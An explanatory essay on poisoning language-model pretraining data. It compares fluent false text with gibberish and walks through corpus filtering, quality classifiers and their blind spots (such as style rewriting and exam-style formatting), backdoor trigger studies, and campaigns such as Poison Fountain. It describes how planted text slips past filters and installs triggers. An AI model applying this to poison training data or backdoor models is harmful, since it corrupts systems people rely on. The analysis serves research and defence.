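# Fluent but False Text as Poison in Language Model Pretraining

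## What fluent false text is and how web text becomes training data

Data poisoning is the planting of text, images or other data where an AI developer is likely to collect it, to change the model the developer trains. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are an obvious target because they learn from trillions of words of mostly public web text, more than anyone could read. Some poisoning uses plain nonsense, and some uses text that reads well but is wrong, such as an encyclopedia entry with a false date, a program with a small bug or a calculation with a bad step. Developers filter web text for quality before training, and a filter that removes nonsense may well let fluent false text through. Whether this makes fluent false text more harmful than nonsense for the same effort depends on how web pages become training data.

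### Pretraining, tokens and held-out loss

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given a stretch of text, it assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model that researchers still use for experiments, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens.

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The model predicts each next token in a huge collection of text, and after every batch of predictions the training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters (the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output) to make the tokens that did come next slightly more probable. Pretraining typically takes one or a few passes over the collection (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024, *The FineWeb Datasets*). Later stages, together called post-training, turn the pretrained model into an assistant that follows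 instructions.

Pretraining teaches a model to predict the text itself, with no separate source of correct answers. If a page gives the wrong year for the opening of a canal, the algorithm raises the probability of that year just as it would have raised the probability of the right one. True statements have an advantage only to the extent that the rest of the collection supports them.

The usual yardstick for a pretrained model is its loss. For each position in a text, take the probability $p$ that the model gave to the token that really came next, and compute $-\log p$. A model that was certain and right scores 0, one that gave the right token a probability of one half scores 0.69, and one that gave it one in a hundred scores 4.6. The loss is the average over many tokens:

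$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(w_i \mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})$$

Held-out loss is this average on clean text that the model has not seen in training, and lower is better. It takes little compute to measure and is sensitive to small differences, so it is the natural way to look for general damage, but it is an imperfect guide to what a model can do. Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*, compared models trained on noisy text and found one that had a lower loss but did about 1.5% worse on text classification.

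### One page's way into the corpus

A web page about the history of a canal might have a menu across the top, two adverts and a few reader comments at the bottom.

Before a web page can become training data, a crawler, which is a program that follows links and saves what it finds, has to reach it. Pages that block crawlers drop out at this stage. Many developers start from Common Crawl, a public archive of website snapshots that goes back to 2007, though some companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, run their own crawlers. Few companies publish what they do next, but *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), a report on an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, describes each stage. The team began with 104 Common Crawl snapshots containing 252.6 billion documents, with many pages appearing several times.

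**Text extraction** comes next. The saved page is HTML, the code a browser uses to display it, and an extraction program keeps the main text while dropping menus, adverts and other surrounding elements. Comments are a borderline case. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) simulated inserting text into the comment sections of archived pages, and the extractor that the Olmo 3 team also used kept 71.9% of the inserted comments.

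**Rule-based filters** then remove pages using crude criteria. In the Olmo 3 pipeline, a blocklist of web addresses removed about 1% of the documents, limits on length 40%, limits on symbols 22%, and a check for internal repetition 13%. Rules for boilerplate lines and odd-looking sentences removed another 6%. None of these filters depends on what the sentences claim, so a tidy page about a canal passes even if its dates are wrong. Thresholds vary widely between developers. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) loosened the rules when they built *CuraWeb*, a web corpus, at the Chinese company Meituan, and kept 34.2 billion of 39.1 billion documents. The conventional thresholds would have kept 12.7 billion.

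**Language identification** drops pages in languages that the developer does not want. In the Olmo 3 pipeline it accounts for only 2.4% of the documents because it ran after most of the other rules. According to *FineWeb2* (2025), only about 40% of the documents in Common Crawl meet the threshold for English, so the same filter would remove about 60% if it ran first.

**Deduplication** removes copies. Exact copies made up 67% of the documents left in the Olmo 3 pool, and near-copies made up 23% of the remainder. Removing both, then cutting repeated passages from the surviving pages, reduced the pool from 38.7 billion documents to 9.7 billion. A falsehood repeated word for word on a thousand pages therefore enters such a corpus about once. Penedo and colleagues found that deduplicating across all snapshots at once left a poor selection of old pages, so they deduplicate each snapshot separately,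 and a page that stays online for years can enter their corpus many times.

**Quality scoring** is the last step. A quality classifier is a small model that gives each document a score, and developers keep the documents that score well. Penedo and colleagues used one to cut their 15 trillion tokens to 1.3 trillion "educational" ones. Ettinger and colleagues sort pages into 24 topics and 20 quality tiers and sample the tiers unequally. In the example they plot, they drop the bottom 40% and include the top 5% seven times. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes deliberately keeping some middling and poor text for variety.

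These filters seem to catch few falsehoods. Li and colleagues report that their model-based filter rejects documents mainly because they are garbled, fragmented or noisy, and seldom because of factual errors. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, found that classifiers score the same content higher after it is rewritten in the style of Wikipedia. At least one web pipeline, described in JD.com's *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026), does score every document for factual accuracy, among other things, but the paper doesn't report how many false statements this removes.

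**Training** uses what remains. For Olmo 3 that was 5.93 trillion tokens, about three quarters of them from web pages.

### Fluent false text and gibberish

Fluent false text reads as competent but contains false facts, faulty code or wrong mathematics.

Fluent text can state a false fact, as in "The Suez Canal, which joins the Mediterranean to the Red Sea, opened in November 1879 after ten years of construction." The canal opened in 1869, but the rest of the sentence is correct.

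Faulty code:

```python
def total(prices):
    result = 0
    for i in range(len(prices) - 1):
        result += prices[i]
    return result
```

The function should add up a list of prices, but the loop stops one item early. Given 3, 4 and 5, it returns 7 instead of 12. It runs without an error message.

Fluent false text can contain wrong mathematics, such as a worked solution that starts from 3x − 6 = 12, continues with 3x = 12 − 6, and concludes that x = 2. The second line should be 3x = 12 + 6, which gives x = 6.

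In all of these examples, the mistake takes up a few characters in a passage that is otherwise fine, so most of the tokens in fluent false text are good training data. A model trained on the canal sentence learns English grammar and some geography along with the wrong year.

Gibberish is text with no readable content, such as random tokens, scrambled words or symbols in no order. Plenty of it exists without anyone planting it, and Ru and colleagues attribute it to decoding errors, websites that defend themselves against crawlers, and unmaintained sites. Developers designed many of their filtering rules to catch gibberish, which tends to break limits on symbols or repetition and to confuse language identifiers.

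Errors can be random or coherent. Random errors follow no rule. For example, one page dates the opening of the Suez Canal to 1879, another dates it to 1858, and a third gives the right date but the wrong length. Coherent errors follow one rule or repeat one claim throughout, as when every page gives 1879 or every loop in a collection of programs stops one item early. A model can learn a coherent error as easily as a true regularity, whereas random errors partly cancel out.

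Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested this by training small models on right and wrong solutions to the same mathematical problems, then measuring how much probability a model gave the correct solution compared with all the wrong ones the error generator could produce. A model that reproduced the mix in its training data would score 50%. With random errors, a model of 86 million parameters reached 59%, while smaller ones did not favor the correct solution. With coherent errors, the share stayed between 43.5% and 48.8% at every size in the main experiments. These are toy models trained only on mathematics, so the exact figures should not be generalized far.

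### Indiscriminate and targeted poisoning

Indiscriminate poisoning means planting text to lower a model's quality in general. Poison Fountain, a public campaign to feed false text to AI crawlers, is an example. Targeted poisoning aims to change one belief or to install a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a trigger phrase sets it off. The survey *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction, between attacks that degrade overall performance and backdoors that leave performance on clean inputs intact.

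Most published experiments on poisoning pretraining data test targeted attacks. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, installed backdoors with 250 planted documents, about 420,000 tokens. In one variant, a trigger made the model switch from English to German. Graf and colleagues added statements favouring one company over a rival, at a poison rate (the share of training tokens that are planted) of 0.1%. Their largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, then preferred the favoured company in 71.5% of comparisons, against 52.5% for a clean model of the same size. Instruction tuning, a part of post-training, reduced the poisoned model's figure to 54.0%. Graf and colleagues also list degrading a model as a possible aim, but their examples, jailbreaks and nonsense answers on certain topics, are targeted in the sense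 used here.

These results concern narrow targets, and they are not evidence that a few hundred false pages can reduce a model's general competence. A trigger phrase occurs nowhere else in the corpus, so the model learns about it only from the handful of poisoned documents, and the corpus may contain little clean text that bears on a question about two similar companies. By contrast, the model learns general competence from the whole corpus. Ru and colleagues mixed random tokens into 8 billion tokens of web text at a rate of 5%, or some 400 million tokens, nearly a thousand times as many as Souly and colleagues needed for a backdoor. Held-out loss rose by about 0.2%. The two measures are not directly comparable, but the gap suggests that results from targeted attacks are a poor guide to indiscriminate damage, which fluent false text would have to cause to make models worse across the board.

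### Damage per token

Three quantities are enough to compare fluent false text with gibberish. The survival rate *s* is the probability that a planted text is still in the corpus after crawling, extraction and filtering. The harm *h* is the loss of model quality that one planted token causes once it reaches training. The cost *c* is what it takes to produce and place one token. Then

damage per token produced = *s* × *h*

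cost of a unit of damage = *c* / (*s* × *h*)

**Every number in this example is invented.** Suppose filters let through 2% of gibberish and 60% of fluent false text. A gibberish token that reaches training does 1 unit of harm, and a fluent false token does half a unit because fluent false text is mostly good English.

| Invented figures | *s* | *h* | *s* × *h* | *c* | *c* / (*s* × *h*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
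| Gibberish | 0.02 | 1 | 0.02 | 1 | 50 |
| Fluent false text | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 10 | 33 |

The fluent text does fifteen times as much damage per token produced, even though it does less damage per token that reaches the training data. It is the cheaper way to do harm as long as each token costs less than fifteen times as much to make and place. At ten times the cost, as in the table, it is somewhat cheaper for the same damage, but at twenty times it would be more expensive.

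Any of the invented figures could be badly off. Graf and colleagues come closest to measuring *s*. Of the planted comments that survived extraction, 5.5% also passed the filters, which makes *s* about 4% overall. Using 4% in place of the table's 60% would give fluent text 0.04 × 0.5 = 0.02, the same as gibberish, but the comparison would be unfair because gibberish in a comment would have to pass the same extractor and sit on the same weak pages. Ordinary comments did little better than the planted ones (7.2% passed the filters), so most of the losses seem to come from the pages and not from the planted text. Such losses affect fluent text and gibberish alike and cancel out of the ratio, though they mean that more of either must be planted to do the same damage. The advantage of fluent text over gibberish therefore depends on how differently the remaining filters treat them, and the evidence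 on that comes from tests of quality classifiers. Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages before training. Graf and colleagues found that about two thirds of planted claims survived this rewriting, while the less natural kinds of poison did not. In a corpus that repeats its best pages, *s* can exceed 1 if one planted token turns into seven.

The evidence for *h* comes from training runs in which researchers add a known amount of bad text and measure the result. Some train a model from scratch. Others use continued pretraining, which is further next-token training of an existing model on new text. This takes far less compute but may not give the same answer. For gibberish, Ru and colleagues found that 5% random tokens raised the loss by 0.2% and 20% raised it by about 1%, a fairly steady rate of 0.04% to 0.05% for each percentage point. Part of this effect is displacement,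 since each junk token replaces a clean one in a run of fixed length, and the gap narrowed when they allowed for this. For fluent false text, *h* is much less certain. It could be higher than for gibberish, because the errors appear in contexts where the model needs to be right. It could also be negative, if the good English around an error such as a wrong date helps the model more than the error harms it.

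The cost *c* is less simple than it looks. Random tokens cost almost nothing to generate, and language models have made fluent prose cheap. It takes more work to produce text that is reliably wrong in ways a filter or checker will miss, and someone then has to get it onto pages that crawlers visit. Developers also pay to check what they collect. The result of the calculation therefore depends partly on the prices of generating text, placing it, and fact-checking a web-scale corpus.

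## Public campaigns to feed false text to AI crawlers

Two campaigns that began in January 2026 try to feed false text to AI crawlers. Poison Fountain distributes faulty code through cooperating websites, and a Reddit community posts invented news. Both have received considerable press coverage, but nobody appears to have measured either one's effect on a trained model.

### Poison Fountain

The Register, a British technology news site, reported on Poison Fountain in January, soon after its launch. According to Futurism's summary of that report, the project asks website owners to steer crawlers towards a "practically endless stream of poisoned training data". The Register's source said the stream is code with logic errors and other bugs. 24sata's *‘Otrovat ćemo vam modele’*, a Croatian news report on the project, adds that the material looks normal. It is therefore fluent false text, more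 like a loop that stops one item early than a page of random characters.

The organisers write on the project's website that they agree with Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, that machine intelligence threatens the human species. They therefore "want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems." They don't expect regulation to be enough, because the technology has already spread around the world, and the source told The Register that "what's left is weapons."

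The same source said that the project's members work for major US AI companies. If so, they may know more than most outsiders about how developers filter their data. But the claim comes from one anonymous person, and no public evidence confirms it.

Futurism wrote in January that it was unclear how many sites would join and whether AI companies could easily filter out the code. No figures on either seem to have been published since. The bugs may or may not follow a pattern. If every program had the same fault, the stream would contain a coherent error, which Krestnikov's small models learned about as readily as the truth. Assorted faults would be closer to random error. "Logic errors and other bugs" suggests assorted faults, but that is a guess from one phrase.

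### The Reddit community and the rabies story

The Reddit community poisonai had 45,000 members when Tom's Guide published *DuckDuckGo's AI falsely claimed Donald Trump died of rabies*, and AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) put the figure at 46,000 in August. Members write posts for AI companies to collect, and most of the posts are too silly to fool a person. Posts have claimed that vanilla soy lattes are legally three bean soup, that blue whales are orange, and that watering a brick can make a house grow.

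In June 2026 members posted that Vice President JD Vance had died of rabies on 5 June and that President Donald Trump had died on 7 June after Vance bit him. *Funcția AI a DuckDuckGo spune utilizatorilor că Trump și Vance au murit*, a Romanian news report by Gândul, mentions dozens of posts that treated Vance's death as fact and criticised AI models for correctly denying it. WKNA49, which Gândul describes as a site that imitates a local newsroom and publishes automated content, then ran the joke as a news story. Tom's Guide mistakenly called WKNA49 an official news channel.

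By 25 June the search engine DuckDuckGo was telling some users, in an AI-written summary, that Trump had died of rabies. The summary cited the WKNA49 story and an ABC News report about a real rabies case in Ohio, which mentioned neither man. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644* (2026) records that DuckDuckGo said its summary feature, Search Assist, had been "deliberately tricked", fixed the result and promised updates. The AI assistant in the Brave browser also repeated the false story. Brave responded that search engines are not oracles of truth and that their results can reflect fabricated articles for a while, until the context becomes clear.

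This incident provides very little evidence about pretraining. On its help page, DuckDuckGo explains that Search Assist scans the web for relevant content, writes a short answer from what it finds, and links to one or two sources. The language model reads those pages as part of its input, and its parameters stay the same. DuckDuckGo also doesn't train the models it uses. *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI* (Dellinger, 2026) lists models from Anthropic, Mistral and OpenAI behind the company's AI tools. The claim was less than three weeks old when the summary appeared, which is very little time for a page to be crawled and filtered and for a model to be pretrained on it and released. DuckDuckGo could also remove the answer without those companies retraining their models.

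To mislead a search summary, a false page only has to be among the few that the system picks for one question. To change a pretrained model, it has to survive every stage of filtering and then outweigh whatever else the corpus contains on the subject. A claim that few other pages discuss, such as a new fictional death, therefore has a good chance of misleading a search summary, but the lack of other pages doesn't help it change a pretrained model.

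Many accounts blur the difference between poisoning a model's training data and planting false text that a system reads while answering. OECD's *DuckDuckGo AI Spreads False Trump Death Story After Reddit Data Poisoning* (2026) presents the incident as data poisoning, in a summary that is itself AI-generated. In *Poisoning AI Training Data*, the security writer Bruce Schneier quotes a journalist who invented a hot-dog-eating championship on his personal website and named himself the best eater among technology reporters. Schneier relates that leading chatbots were repeating the claim less than 24 hours later, which suggests that they were reading the page live. Research covered by 404 Media, in which short passages in single comments got AI agents to produce spam, also concerns what a system reads while answering.

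The Reddit posts could still enter a later pretraining corpus. A media researcher at Monash University told AdNews that AI companies are running out of natural text and value Reddit because people write it. He thinks "they're prepared to take the poisoning" to get grammar, vocabulary and jargon. AdNews cites no developer who confirms this, but it is consistent with the possibility that fluent false text does little harm per token, or even helps.

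Crawler traps such as Nepenthes, Iocaine and Cloudflare's AI Labyrinth lead crawlers through endless machine-made pages of meaningless or irrelevant text. They are mainly meant to waste the crawler operator's time and computing power, so they can work even if none of their pages reach a model. Alden (2026), in *Poisoning scraperbots with iocaine*, describes the hope that scraping will stop being economically viable.

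### The premise that a little poison is enough

Poison Fountain's source told The Register that a relatively small amount of malicious data can spoil a model. 24sata connects this to *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, by Souly and colleagues, which Anthropic published in October 2025 with the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and others. The paper is good evidence that a small number of poisoned samples can make a model misbehave when it sees a trigger, but the campaign depends on such samples lowering a model's general quality.

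Souly and colleagues trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. For each size, they used about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a ratio that earlier research had found efficient, so the smallest model trained on about 12 billion tokens and the largest on 260 billion. They also trained the two smaller sizes at half and double that ratio. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random into each corpus and ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

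Each poisoned document consisted of ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then random tokens. If the attack worked, the model would write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce gibberish. To test this, the team had each model continue 300 passages with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of the continuations. Perplexity, which is $e^{L}$ where $L$ is the loss, measures how unpredictable a text is. A perplexity of 50 corresponds to picking among 50 equally probable tokens at every step. The team counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

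With 250 documents the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, and with 100 documents the attack failed. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The researchers also resumed training an existing model of 6.9 billion parameters, with poison rates from 0.1% to 5%. Their success at installing the switch from English to German depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. The same was true when they fine-tuned a finished assistant model, even with a hundred times more clean data.

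So the count needed for a trigger hardly grows with the corpus. A crude way to see why is to count examples. Suppose a model has seen a certain context followed by the planted text $n_{\text{false}}$ times and by ordinary text $n_{\text{true}}$ times. If it simply reproduces those proportions, the probability it gives the planted text is

$$q \approx \frac{n_{\text{false}}}{n_{\text{false}} + n_{\text{true}}}$$

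For a trigger phrase, which the clean text lacks, $n_{\text{true}}$ is zero and $q$ is close to 1, however large the corpus. (The formula leaves out that a model needs some minimum number of examples to learn anything, which is presumably why 100 documents were too few.)

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a corpus gives the correct opening year of the Suez Canal 10,000 times and someone plants 250 pages with the wrong one. Then $q$ is about 2.4%. In a corpus twenty times larger, with 200,000 correct mentions, $q$ falls to about 0.12% with the same 250 pages, and it would take 5,000 pages to get back to 2.4%. For anything that clean text covers well, the poison has to grow with the corpus to keep $q$ the same. This includes ordinary programming, since a web-scale corpus contains an enormous number of correct loops. The near-constant result therefore gives Poison Fountain, which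 plants this kind of text, little reason to expect success.

None of this is exact, because real models generalise. A model trained on buggy programs might learn that programs are often buggy, which could have wider effects than the count suggests. The measured effects of bad training code matter more here than the formula.

Souly and colleagues also designed their experiments to avoid general damage. They assume an attacker who wants to keep the backdoor hidden, and so wants the model to stay as capable as before when the trigger is absent. In the fine-tuning experiments, the poisoned models did about as well on standard benchmarks as the unpoisoned ones. A campaigner who repeated the result exactly would leave the model working normally for everyone who does not type the trigger.

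The effect of Ru and colleagues' random tokens can be roughly extrapolated to larger models. If a poison rate of 5% raises the loss by the same 0.2% in larger runs, which nobody has shown, that increase would take 13 billion junk tokens in the 13-billion-parameter model, about 31,000 times as many as the trigger needed. In Olmo 3's corpus of 5.93 trillion tokens, it would take around 300 billion. Fluent false text may be far more harmful than random tokens. But even if each token did a hundred times the damage, and the damage stayed proportional to the amount, Olmo 3 would still require about 3 billion tokens, or 1.8 million documents of the length that Souly and colleagues used. These figures count only tokens that get through the filters.

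The researchers acknowledge limits even to their result on triggers. They tested only a few kinds of backdoor. Further training on clean text weakened the one they tested for persistence, and they did not test whether any would survive realistic post-training. They note in their ethics statement that they have not demonstrated a successful end-to-end attack.

### Poisoning as protest

Campaigners defend poisoning on two grounds. Poison Fountain argues that AI is dangerous. The other argument, more common among artists and writers, is that companies took people's work without asking and now sell products that compete with them. Futurism notes that many people consider the scraping unethical and illegal, and that it has led to numerous copyright lawsuits. An essay that Stuff (2026) republished from The Conversation places poisoning in the tradition of civil disobedience. It cites Rosa Parks,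 who set off a 13-month boycott by defying segregated seating on an Alabama bus, and workers who salted hotel sugar bowls or broke farm machinery to win better conditions.

A protest against scraping can succeed without harming any model if it draws attention or makes developers spend more on checking what they collect. A campaign to slow down a dangerous technology by damaging it succeeds only if the models get worse, and the arithmetic above suggests that a small number of pages is unlikely to do that.

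The comparison with Parks is also loose. She refused openly and in person, whereas Poison Fountain's organisers are anonymous and their method depends on the developer not noticing. The hotel workers are a closer match, but salt in the sugar bowl affects the guest as well as the employer.

Wilkowski (2026), in *AI poisoning*, a post on a Polish digital humanities blog, finds it hard to count AI poisoning as resistance because it changes so little. Artists who add protective noise to their pictures have to know that the tools exist and apply them one work at a time. People who want to copy an artist's style can get around the protection in many ways, including resizing the picture. Attacks on an individual user's chatbot have very little reach, and the company eventually updates its defences. He argues that an effective attack would have to make AI useless for at least some critical purposes.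 He sees poisoning training data as an attempt to do that, since developers have less control over such a huge mass of text.

Souly and colleagues defend publishing their work by describing a similar imbalance, in which the attacker has to choose the poisoned samples first and the defender can inspect the data and the trained model afterwards. This favours the developer in the long run, but not necessarily when the poison looks like the text around it, because a developer can only remove what it can recognise, and checking trillions of tokens for errors costs money.

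TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* accepts that the anger over training data is justified but argues that poisoning would harm the wrong people. AI companies filter and review their data, so commercial chatbots are hard targets. Systems in hospitals, banks and government agencies often rely on narrower datasets with fewer security checks. The article's hypothetical example is a medical AI assistant that gives excellent advice except about one medical condition.

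The two halves of this objection are compatible if large developers filter well and smaller ones don't, since poison can only hurt models whose developers fail to remove it. A campaign against the biggest companies would then mostly harm organisations with less money, such as universities that train on public web collections. How likely this is depends on how much fluent false text gets past smaller developers' filters. TechRadar cites no case of this happening, and the medical example describes a precise, targeted attack, which neither campaign seems to be attempting.

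The rabies story is the only concrete example supporting the collateral-harm argument. The false summary reached users of DuckDuckGo, which, as Dellinger points out, had been promoting itself that same month as an alternative to AI-filled search. The harm was small and short-lived, and it came through search. Still, it fits fairly well with 24sata's warning that a contest of poison and countermeasures would hurt everyone who relies on search and summaries.

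Reddit declined to act against the community. A spokesperson told AdNews that the community's posts are "clearly satire" and so would not generally count as misleading under the site's rules. That defence depends on the posts being absurd, and it would be much harder to make for a plausible wrong date or a subtle bug, which a person could copy in good faith.

### What developers have said

Rambler's *Как работает отравление ИИ?*, a Russian summary of a MakeUseOf article, reports that most large AI companies rarely comment publicly on poisoning or ignore it. OpenAI is one of the few to have acknowledged that its crawlers run into poisoning attempts. This confirms that people try, but doesn't show whether any of the text reached a model or had an effect. By putting its name to the research on triggers, Anthropic has acknowledged a risk in principle. The clear admissions of having been fooled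 come from search companies and concern what their systems read online.

Nobody seems to have published a measurement of either campaign's effect on the pretraining of a deployed model. Outsiders would struggle to produce one because they would need to know what was in the corpus and compare the model with an otherwise identical one trained without the planted text. Companies that sell chatbots rarely disclose their corpora or pay to train a second model for comparison. Rambler concludes that it is impossible to prove broad effectiveness. That seems too strong, because open projects such as Olmo 3 document their filtering, and a researcher could search a public corpus for Poison Fountain's code and count how much of it survived. This would give a survival rate for one real campaign, but it wouldn't measure the harm.

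## What quality filters check and what passes them

Developers usually build a quality classifier by collecting examples of good pages and training a small, fast model to recognise more of them. The examples come either from a larger model that grades sample pages or from a collection of text the developer already trusts. The classifier can learn to spot errors only if those examples separate accurate pages from inaccurate ones.

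### Copying a larger model's grades

The best-documented classifier is the one Penedo and colleagues used to make FineWeb-Edu, their 1.3-trillion-token educational corpus. They had Meta's Llama 3 70B grade 460,000 random pages from one Common Crawl snapshot from 0 to 5 for educational value. Llama added up points from a list of criteria, which worked better than asking for a single number. The team told it to focus on school-level teaching so that it would not favor highly technical pages such as scientific abstracts.

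Llama is too slow to grade trillions of tokens, so the team trained a much smaller model to copy its grades. They used an embedding model, a network of 110 million parameters that turns similar texts into similar lists of numbers. They fitted a weighted sum of those numbers to Llama's grades on 410,000 of the pages and left the network unchanged. They round the resulting score for each page to a whole number and keep pages that score 3 or more.

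The team checked the copy against Llama on the other 50,000 pages and reported an F1 score of 82%. F1 combines precision $P$, the share of accepted pages that Llama would also have accepted, with recall $R$, the share of Llama's accepted pages that the small model finds:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

If both were 82%, nearly one in five accepted pages would have a Llama grade below 3. The calculation takes Llama's grades as correct, so it measures only how well the filter reproduces them.

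The filter works well for its intended purpose. Penedo and colleagues trained models of 1.71 billion parameters on 350 billion tokens each. Filtering raised their scores from 46% to 57% on ARC, a set of school science questions, and from 33% to 37% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects. Developers therefore have a good reason to use such a classifier even if it never catches a false statement.

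The embedding model also takes at most 512 tokens at a time, or roughly 400 words. Some developers score only the opening of each document, so they miss anything wrong further down a long page.

### Copying a trusted collection

The other common method trains a classifier without grades. The developer picks a small reference set of text that seems good and trains the classifier to tell it apart from a random sample of web pages. Pages that look most like the reference set get the highest scores.

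DCLM, another public web corpus, uses a classifier of this kind. *GneissWeb* (2025) describes the classifier's reference set as OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of instructions and answers, plus popular posts from the Reddit forum Explain Like I'm Five, where people explain things in simple terms. The instructions and answers are mostly machine-written and the forum posts were included because readers voted for them, neither of which guarantees accuracy. The classifier uses fastText, a very simple method based on words and short word sequences, so it needs little enough computation to run on billions of pages.

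Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, worked out what such a classifier is doing in the ideal case. Let $p_{\text{ref}}(x)$ be the probability of finding page $x$ in the reference set and $p_{\text{web}}(x)$ the probability of finding it in the ordinary web sample. The score is

$$s(x) = \frac{p_{\text{ref}}(x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x) + p_{\text{web}}(x)}$$

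so all that matters is the ratio between the two probabilities. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a page about the Suez Canal is three times as probable in the reference set as on the web. Its score is 0.75. Now change the opening year from 1869 to 1879. The page becomes less probable in both collections, say ten times less, and the score is still 0.75. It would fall only if the wrong year were rarer in the reference set than on the web, relative to the right one. If the change made the page twenty times less probable in the reference set and ten times less on the web, the ratio would be 1.5 and the score 0.6. A page of random characters, on the other hand, is very improbable in a collection of tidy explanations and not that unusual on the web, so its score is close to zero.

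Real classifiers are cruder than the formula. Nait Saada and colleagues used one that compresses a whole document into 384 numbers, and changing a single digit in a date would probably not change those numbers much.

Their experiments suggest that this sort of filter is mainly good for throwing out bad pages. They trained models of 350 million parameters on increasingly selective slices of a web corpus. Scores on school science questions generally rose as the filter got stricter, but the models' loss on the reference set often got worse, so the filtered pages were not simply becoming more like the reference text. The researchers also tested whether the classifier's scores meet a stricter definition of quality, under which training on better text helps a model even on worse text. This mostly held when they made the worse text by shuffling the tokens of some documents, but not when they ranked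 documents by classifier score. They concluded that the score is closer to a measure of style or subject.

The choice of examples used to train a classifier can strongly raise the ranking of some kinds of page. In *Gaperon*, a report on a set of French and English models, Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) mixed 35 exam items into 99,965 ordinary web pages and had four classifiers rank all 100,000. Each item was a separate document with a question, any answer choices and the correct solution. The DCLM classifier put every item from MMLU and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, in the top 5%. The classifier that Godey and colleagues built gave these items no particular advantage.

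If a developer keeps only the top 5% of pages and one kind of document always passes, that kind becomes $1/0.05 = 20$ times as common in what remains. Godey and colleagues were worried about leaked exam questions, which make models look better than they are. The poison rate would rise by the same factor if planted text had the same format as those questions, for example neat mathematics problems with a false step in the solution. Their experiment did not test whether wrong solutions would rank as high as right ones, because every solution in it was correct.

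### What the graders look for

None of the five criteria in the public instructions that Penedo and colleagues gave Llama concerns factual accuracy, though a classifier that copies Llama's grades could in principle learn something about truth if Llama took it into account. The first two points are for having some information on an educational subject. The third is for a coherent page that introduces ideas from the school curriculum, and the fourth is for something like a textbook chapter or tutorial in a clear and consistent style, perhaps with exercises and solutions. The last is for detailed reasoning and thorough insight that is easy to follow. A tidy algebra worksheet with a sign error in every solution could meet the wording of all five criteria.

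Llama may well have given lower grades for educational value to pages full of obvious mistakes, even if nobody asked it to, because a large model has stored facts such as when the Suez Canal opened. But the small model would have to learn from the grades alone which pages contained mistakes, and it can store far fewer facts than Llama. It could learn to recognize the kinds of pages that tend to be wrong, such as rambling posts about miracle cures, but it would have little basis for giving a lower grade to a careful-looking page with a wrong date.

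Human graders have worked from similar instructions. *Data, Data Everywhere* (2024) describes an NVIDIA classifier for which three people labelled each of 25,000 Common Crawl documents as high, medium or low quality. High-quality text had to be grammatical, well written and coherent, with complete sentences, no boilerplate and "useful content". Medium-quality text could have small grammatical errors or jump between topics. Neither definition required the text to be true, and the closest criterion was "useful content". The classifier agreed with the human labels 83% of the time.

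*Meta-rater* (2025), which combines many quality scores into one, lists educational value, fluency and writing style among the criteria that earlier developers used. It adds four more, including readability and complexity of reasoning, and a false page can score well on all of those too.

At least one set of quality labels does take accuracy into account. Godey and colleagues had Llama 3.1 70B label 500,000 documents as low, medium or high quality using six criteria. The first was content accuracy, meaning factual reliability and the use of credible sources, and the others were clarity, coherence, grammar, depth and general usefulness. Godey and colleagues credit the list to the work behind NVIDIA's classifier, but the definitions printed in *Data, Data Everywhere* emphasize grammar and coherence. NVIDIA's graders may have had fuller guidance.

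Even here, accuracy is one of six criteria combined into a single label, so a fluent false page could lose marks for accuracy and still be rated medium or high. The small model that copies the labels has an F1 of about 75%, and most of its mistakes are between neighbouring labels. Of the 2,630 test documents it rated high, Llama had rated 1,930 high, 623 medium and 77 low. Godey and colleagues don't report how often either model detected a false statement. That figure is also missing for the JD.com pipeline that also scores documents for accuracy. An accuracy criterion shows that the developers care about truth, but its effect on the corpus depends on whether the grader can detect falsehoods and whether the small model can learn to do the same.

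### The same facts in an encyclopedia's style

Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz measured how much style alone can change a score. They had the language model Qwen 2.5 72B rewrite 100,000 random pages from FineWeb, the larger corpus that FineWeb-Edu comes from, in the style of Wikipedia articles. They instructed the model to keep all the facts, names, dates and places, add nothing new, and stay within 10% of the original length. The FineWeb-Edu classifier then scored both versions, as did two NVIDIA classifiers built the same way but with different language models as the graders.

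| Classifier | Mean score, original | Mean score, rewritten | Rejections reversed at a cut-off of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.19 | 1.49 | 6% |
| NVIDIA, graded by Mixtral | 1.17 | 1.60 | over 7% |
| NVIDIA, graded by Nemotron | 1.18 | 1.59 | 5% |

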